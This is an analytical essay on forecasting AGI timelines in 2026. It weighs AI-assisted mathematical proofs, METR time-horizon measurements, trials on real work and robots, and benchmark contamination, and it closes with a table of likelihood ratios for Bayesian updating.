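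The proof was joint work. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, describes steering the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof shows that a machine can contribute a new idea to a very hard problem, but it is weaker evidence about what a machine can do alone.

OpenAI's results are better evidence on that point. On 24 November it released its model's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The conjecture concerns flat-sided shapes in many dimensions. It said that the shortest route along the edges from one corner to another never needs more edges than some fixed power of the number of sides. Gil Kalai and Daniel Kleitman had proved one of the best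 upper bounds on that route's length in 1992. Lean, a proof-checking program, confirmed the disproof.

OpenAI had also posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That total is valuable because it lets forecasters calculate a success rate. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems and presumably failed on most of the rest.

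OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Those three are 0.4% of the 722, but that counts only mistakes caught within a day. The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code. A proof that Lean has checked can't contain an error like this, so any further withdrawals should come mainly from the other 55%.

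On the fairer reading, Landgrebe and Smith's prediction has failed. They could reply that it was never about mathematics, since they distinguish systems that explicit equations can capture from complex ones such as people and societies, and the rules governing a proof don't change. That is a reasonable defence of their main thesis, but they would have to give up the prediction about new sequences, which made no exception for mathematics. They would be left with a claim about open-ended settings, such as running a business through a crisis unlike any on record. They would help forecasters by naming one such task and the score at which they would change their minds.

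The proofs bear less directly on Penrose's view. His argument from Gödel's theorem never implied that a machine couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis, since any single provable theorem follows from some set of axioms. But mathematical insight was his main example of something no computation can supply. Each new mathematical idea a computer contributes makes it harder to believe that such ideas require unknown physics.

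### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models.

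METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the next step is to fit a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. One can write the curve as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* says how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 0.86. The model then has an 80% chance on tasks of about 5.4 hours and a 12% chance on tasks of 270 hours. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that somebody can hand over a day's work and rely on getting it back finished.

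*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a time horizon of 27 hours for the best public model. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. The update uses new, harder tasks with answers that can be checked, and finds that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold per year. If that continued, models would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months.

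A forecaster using that extrapolation should trust the doubling time more than the 27-hour figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts that failed and tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

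Multiplying task length by the same factor can add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of METR's trend less impressive, but not the recent part, because difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes.

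There have also been few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 fell. Their topics were public, so a company could have trained towards them, perhaps by accident. Having so few tasks also makes the estimates noisy. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecasts much too conservative. November's 27 hours is close to her original median, although METR had changed the tasks by then. Someone who had moved their AGI dates a long way because of the 12-hour estimate alone would have been reacting mostly to noise.

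### Work that is hard to check

METR's main figure covers tasks that a program can mark. This matters because developers train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that it may not have sped up as much in other work.

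METR therefore added tasks that need judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on such tasks too, but the 3.6-month doubling doesn't apply to them.

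Trials on real jobs support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

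Part of that gap probably comes from the comparison itself, since the tasks people give AI at work are full of unwritten context and the three sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace, so the forecast should depend mainly on whether the gap grows. If real work stays behind the tests by that much, the case for AGI soon is only slightly weaker. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam says it is, the case for a later date is much stronger.

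METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

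Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI development at the AI Futures Project, responded within days. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of this happening by the end of 2028. If AI is speeding up its own development, AGI is more likely to arrive soon. But outsiders can't check the estimate, and METR acknowledges that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. A modest update seems right until more of the evidence is public.

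### Robots

None of this helps much in forecasting AGI if the definition includes physical work. The relevant results for those forecasts come from robots, and two good ones appeared in 2026.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. With so few episodes, the true rate could be ten points higher or lower. The result is interesting mainly because Astra is not a specialised robot controller. Its performance suggests that some physical skill carries over from data that is cheaper to collect than the kind Dettmers has in mind.

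*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time. If that rate applies to each part, a robot that handles a hundred parts an hour makes about four mistakes an hour, so somebody still has to stand nearby. A production line is also one of the easiest places for a robot to work because the same parts turn up in the same places, whereas a plumber works in a different house every day.

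These results make it somewhat more likely that AGI will arrive soon under definitions that include physical abilities, though physical AGI is clearly further away than the purely intellectual kind. Trials in unfamiliar homes or on building sites would be much more informative than a gain of another point or two on the production line.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Critics often object that AI companies' test scores are worthless because the answers were in the models' training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue this in detail, using as their main example SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which the best systems scored nearly 80%.

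In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on this test. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). They also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

A model scores too high when it remembers a solution and too low when the test rejects correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith stress the first fault, but the second matters just as much to a forecaster. If nobody could fairly solve any of the 82 flawed problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A forecaster who saw scores level off near 80% could then mistake the test's flaws for a limit on AI.

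A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, uses private code that models are unlikely to have seen. The best models scored about 23% on it when it came out, compared with more than 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith admit that some of this drop is because the new problems are longer and harder.

The objection clearly applies to any fixed test with published answers, including the popular multiple-choice science exams. Leaderboards where users vote for the better of two replies have a different problem, because some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best. The objection partly applies to METR's tasks, because their topics are public. It hardly applies to the proofs, because there was no known proof of the Riemann hypothesis to leak in 2025.

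When an AI is said to have solved a lesser-known open problem, the claim needs checking against the literature, because someone may have already published a solution in an obscure paper. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found published solutions that the person who maintains a list of Erdős problems didn't know about, which is useful but isn't the same as producing new proofs.

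Landgrebe and Smith write that it would be a mistake to treat failures of benchmarks as support for their thesis, because a faulty benchmark doesn't show that the thing it was built to measure is absent. They are right, and a forecaster should give scores from such benchmarks very little weight in either direction.

### Fire alarms and announcements

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will settle whether AGI is near, so forecasters cannot wait for one instead of weighing the evidence. He cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when seated with two actors who ignored it. He says the main function of a fire alarm is to make it common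 knowledge that there is a fire, so that people can leave without looking foolish. He expects no equivalent for AGI and thinks some experts will keep calling it distant until it is very close, because it feels far away to them and they have no theory of which steps come last.

He describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could *not* do within two years. After a silence, one suggested a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another suggested scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". The second forecast held, but only just. A language model scored about 90% in 2019.

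In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, doubts that fear of embarrassment explains most inaction. She points out that groups often deal with shared dangers without any alarm, through published evidence, expert statements and ordinary argument.

The events of 2026 support each of them in part. In September Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and in October Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it never could, so there is no signal that everybody accepts. But Lifland and colleagues, who had published their earlier dates in detail, changed them within a week of METR's assessment. Forecasters don't need such a signal if they write down in advance what would change their minds, and Yudkowsky's question to the panel is a good way to get them to write it down.

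Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave no definition when they claimed that AGI is already here, so checking the claim requires choosing one. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers *every* mainly non-physical occupation. A single such occupation that AI can't do would therefore refute the claim, and Epoch AI's trial with its own work comes close to providing one. New theorems can't establish the claim, however many AI proves. Someone who only requires a machine that can attempt almost any intellectual task, and do many of them better than most people, can fairly say that AGI exists.

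Nvidia's and OpenAI's announcements about AGI should hardly change a forecast. Nvidia sells the chips and OpenAI sells the model, so both had reasons to make them whether or not AGI was close. If an announcement came with a list of tasks and results from outside testers, the evidence would be those results.

### What should raise "never" or "later"

A forecaster who can't name an observation that would make AGI look less likely isn't really forecasting, and at least three would qualify.

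The first kind of evidence is a proof that no machine can do some part of what people do. To be strong evidence against AGI, it would have to cover every kind of machine and pass the kind of audit that existing arguments fail. Such a proof should greatly raise the probability that AGI never arrives, even if it were published during rapid progress. A proof that covered only systems that learn from text should instead raise the probability that AGI arrives later.

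The second is a plateau. Genewein and colleagues allow that the current approach may run into its natural limits by the end of the decade, for example because good training data runs out. If performance on new, hard tasks stayed flat for three years while inputs grew a thousandfold, as they would at recent rates, "soon" would look much less likely. If performance stayed flat because investors had stopped funding that growth, we would learn very little about AI. The probability of "never" shouldn't rise much in either case, because one method can stall while another goes on to succeed, as happened with AI based on handwritten rules.

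A plateau is also hard to recognise. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, since a small gain in score may reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. A flat line on one chart is therefore weak evidence of a plateau. Flat lines on several unrelated tests, together with users who see no benefit from new models, would be much stronger evidence.

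Tests that could reveal a limit are becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist labour and could easily cost over a million dollars. If nobody pays for such tests, the failure to observe a limit will be partly due to a lack of testing.

The third kind of evidence is a task that AI still can't do while it improves at everything related. Designing useful evaluations and choosing which research to pursue are candidates today. One year of failure would mean little, but ten years of well-funded failure at a task that ordinary professionals manage would suggest that AI was missing something important, and would give some support to those who think it always will. The forecaster has to name the task beforehand, since there will always be something that the latest model can't do.

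### Putting numbers on the observations

The table gives each observation two illustrative likelihood ratios, both measured against "later". For example, the 2.5 in the first row would suit a forecaster who in January 2026 put the chance of such proofs that year at 25% if AGI was coming soon and 10% if it was coming later. Readers who disagree with the numbers can substitute their own.

| Observation | "Never" against "later" | "Soon" against "later" | Reason |
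|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps to settle famous open problems | 0.5 | 2.5 | Some impossibility arguments led us to expect failure, but mathematics has fixed rules and checkable answers |
| Time horizons reach 27 hours and double every 3.6 months | 0.9 | 2 | The pace is well measured, but only for checkable tasks |
| AI appears to speed up work at Anthropic | 1 | 1.4 | It could shorten the path to AGI, but most of the evidence is secret |
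| Models fall short on judgement and real work | 1.1 | 0.6 | AGI needs these skills, though models are improving at them |
| Robots succeed at simple physical tasks | 0.9 | 1.2 | The settings are easy; the ratio should be higher if AGI includes physical work |
| High scores on an old public test | 1 | 1 | Models may have seen the answers |
| An executive says that AGI has arrived | 1 | 1 | The speaker gains from saying it either way |
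| *Not seen:* three flat years while inputs grow a thousandfold | 1.2 | 0.1 | One method can stall while another succeeds |
| *Not seen:* ten years of failure at one task named in advance | 2 | 0.1 | Something important may be missing |
| *Not seen:* a proof of impossibility that survives an audit | 20 | 1 | Such a proof could still contain a mistake that nobody has noticed |

A forecaster can use the table by multiplying the probabilities of "never" and "soon" by their respective ratios, leaving "later" as it is, and rescaling so that the three add up to 100%. For example, a forecaster who began 2026 with 6% on "never", 24% on "soon" and 70% on "later" would use the first row to get 3, 60 and 70, which rescale to about 2%, 45% and 53%.

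The easiest mistake is to use that row three times, for the Riemann hypothesis, the Hirsch conjecture and the October manuscripts, which would raise the probability of "soon" to 84%. But once a forecaster knows that models of this generation can produce new mathematics, another famous proof a few days later is no great surprise. The relevant ratio is how much more probable the second proof is under "soon" than under "later" *given the first one*, and it is probably not much above 1.

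The same problem affects different rows. Multiplying all the ratios for what people have seen so far gives 62% for "soon". But the proofs, the time horizons and the speed-up at Anthropic all result partly from companies learning to train models on problems with checkable answers. Someone who already knows about the proofs might cut the ratio for time horizons from 2 to 1.3, and the one for Anthropic from 1.4 to 1.2. That gives 48% for "soon", 50% for "later" and 2% for "never".

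Other people's forecasts can rest on evidence a reader has already used. Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. A reader who updates on that estimate, and then again on the news that well-known forecasters now expect automated AI research in 2027, has counted the estimate twice.
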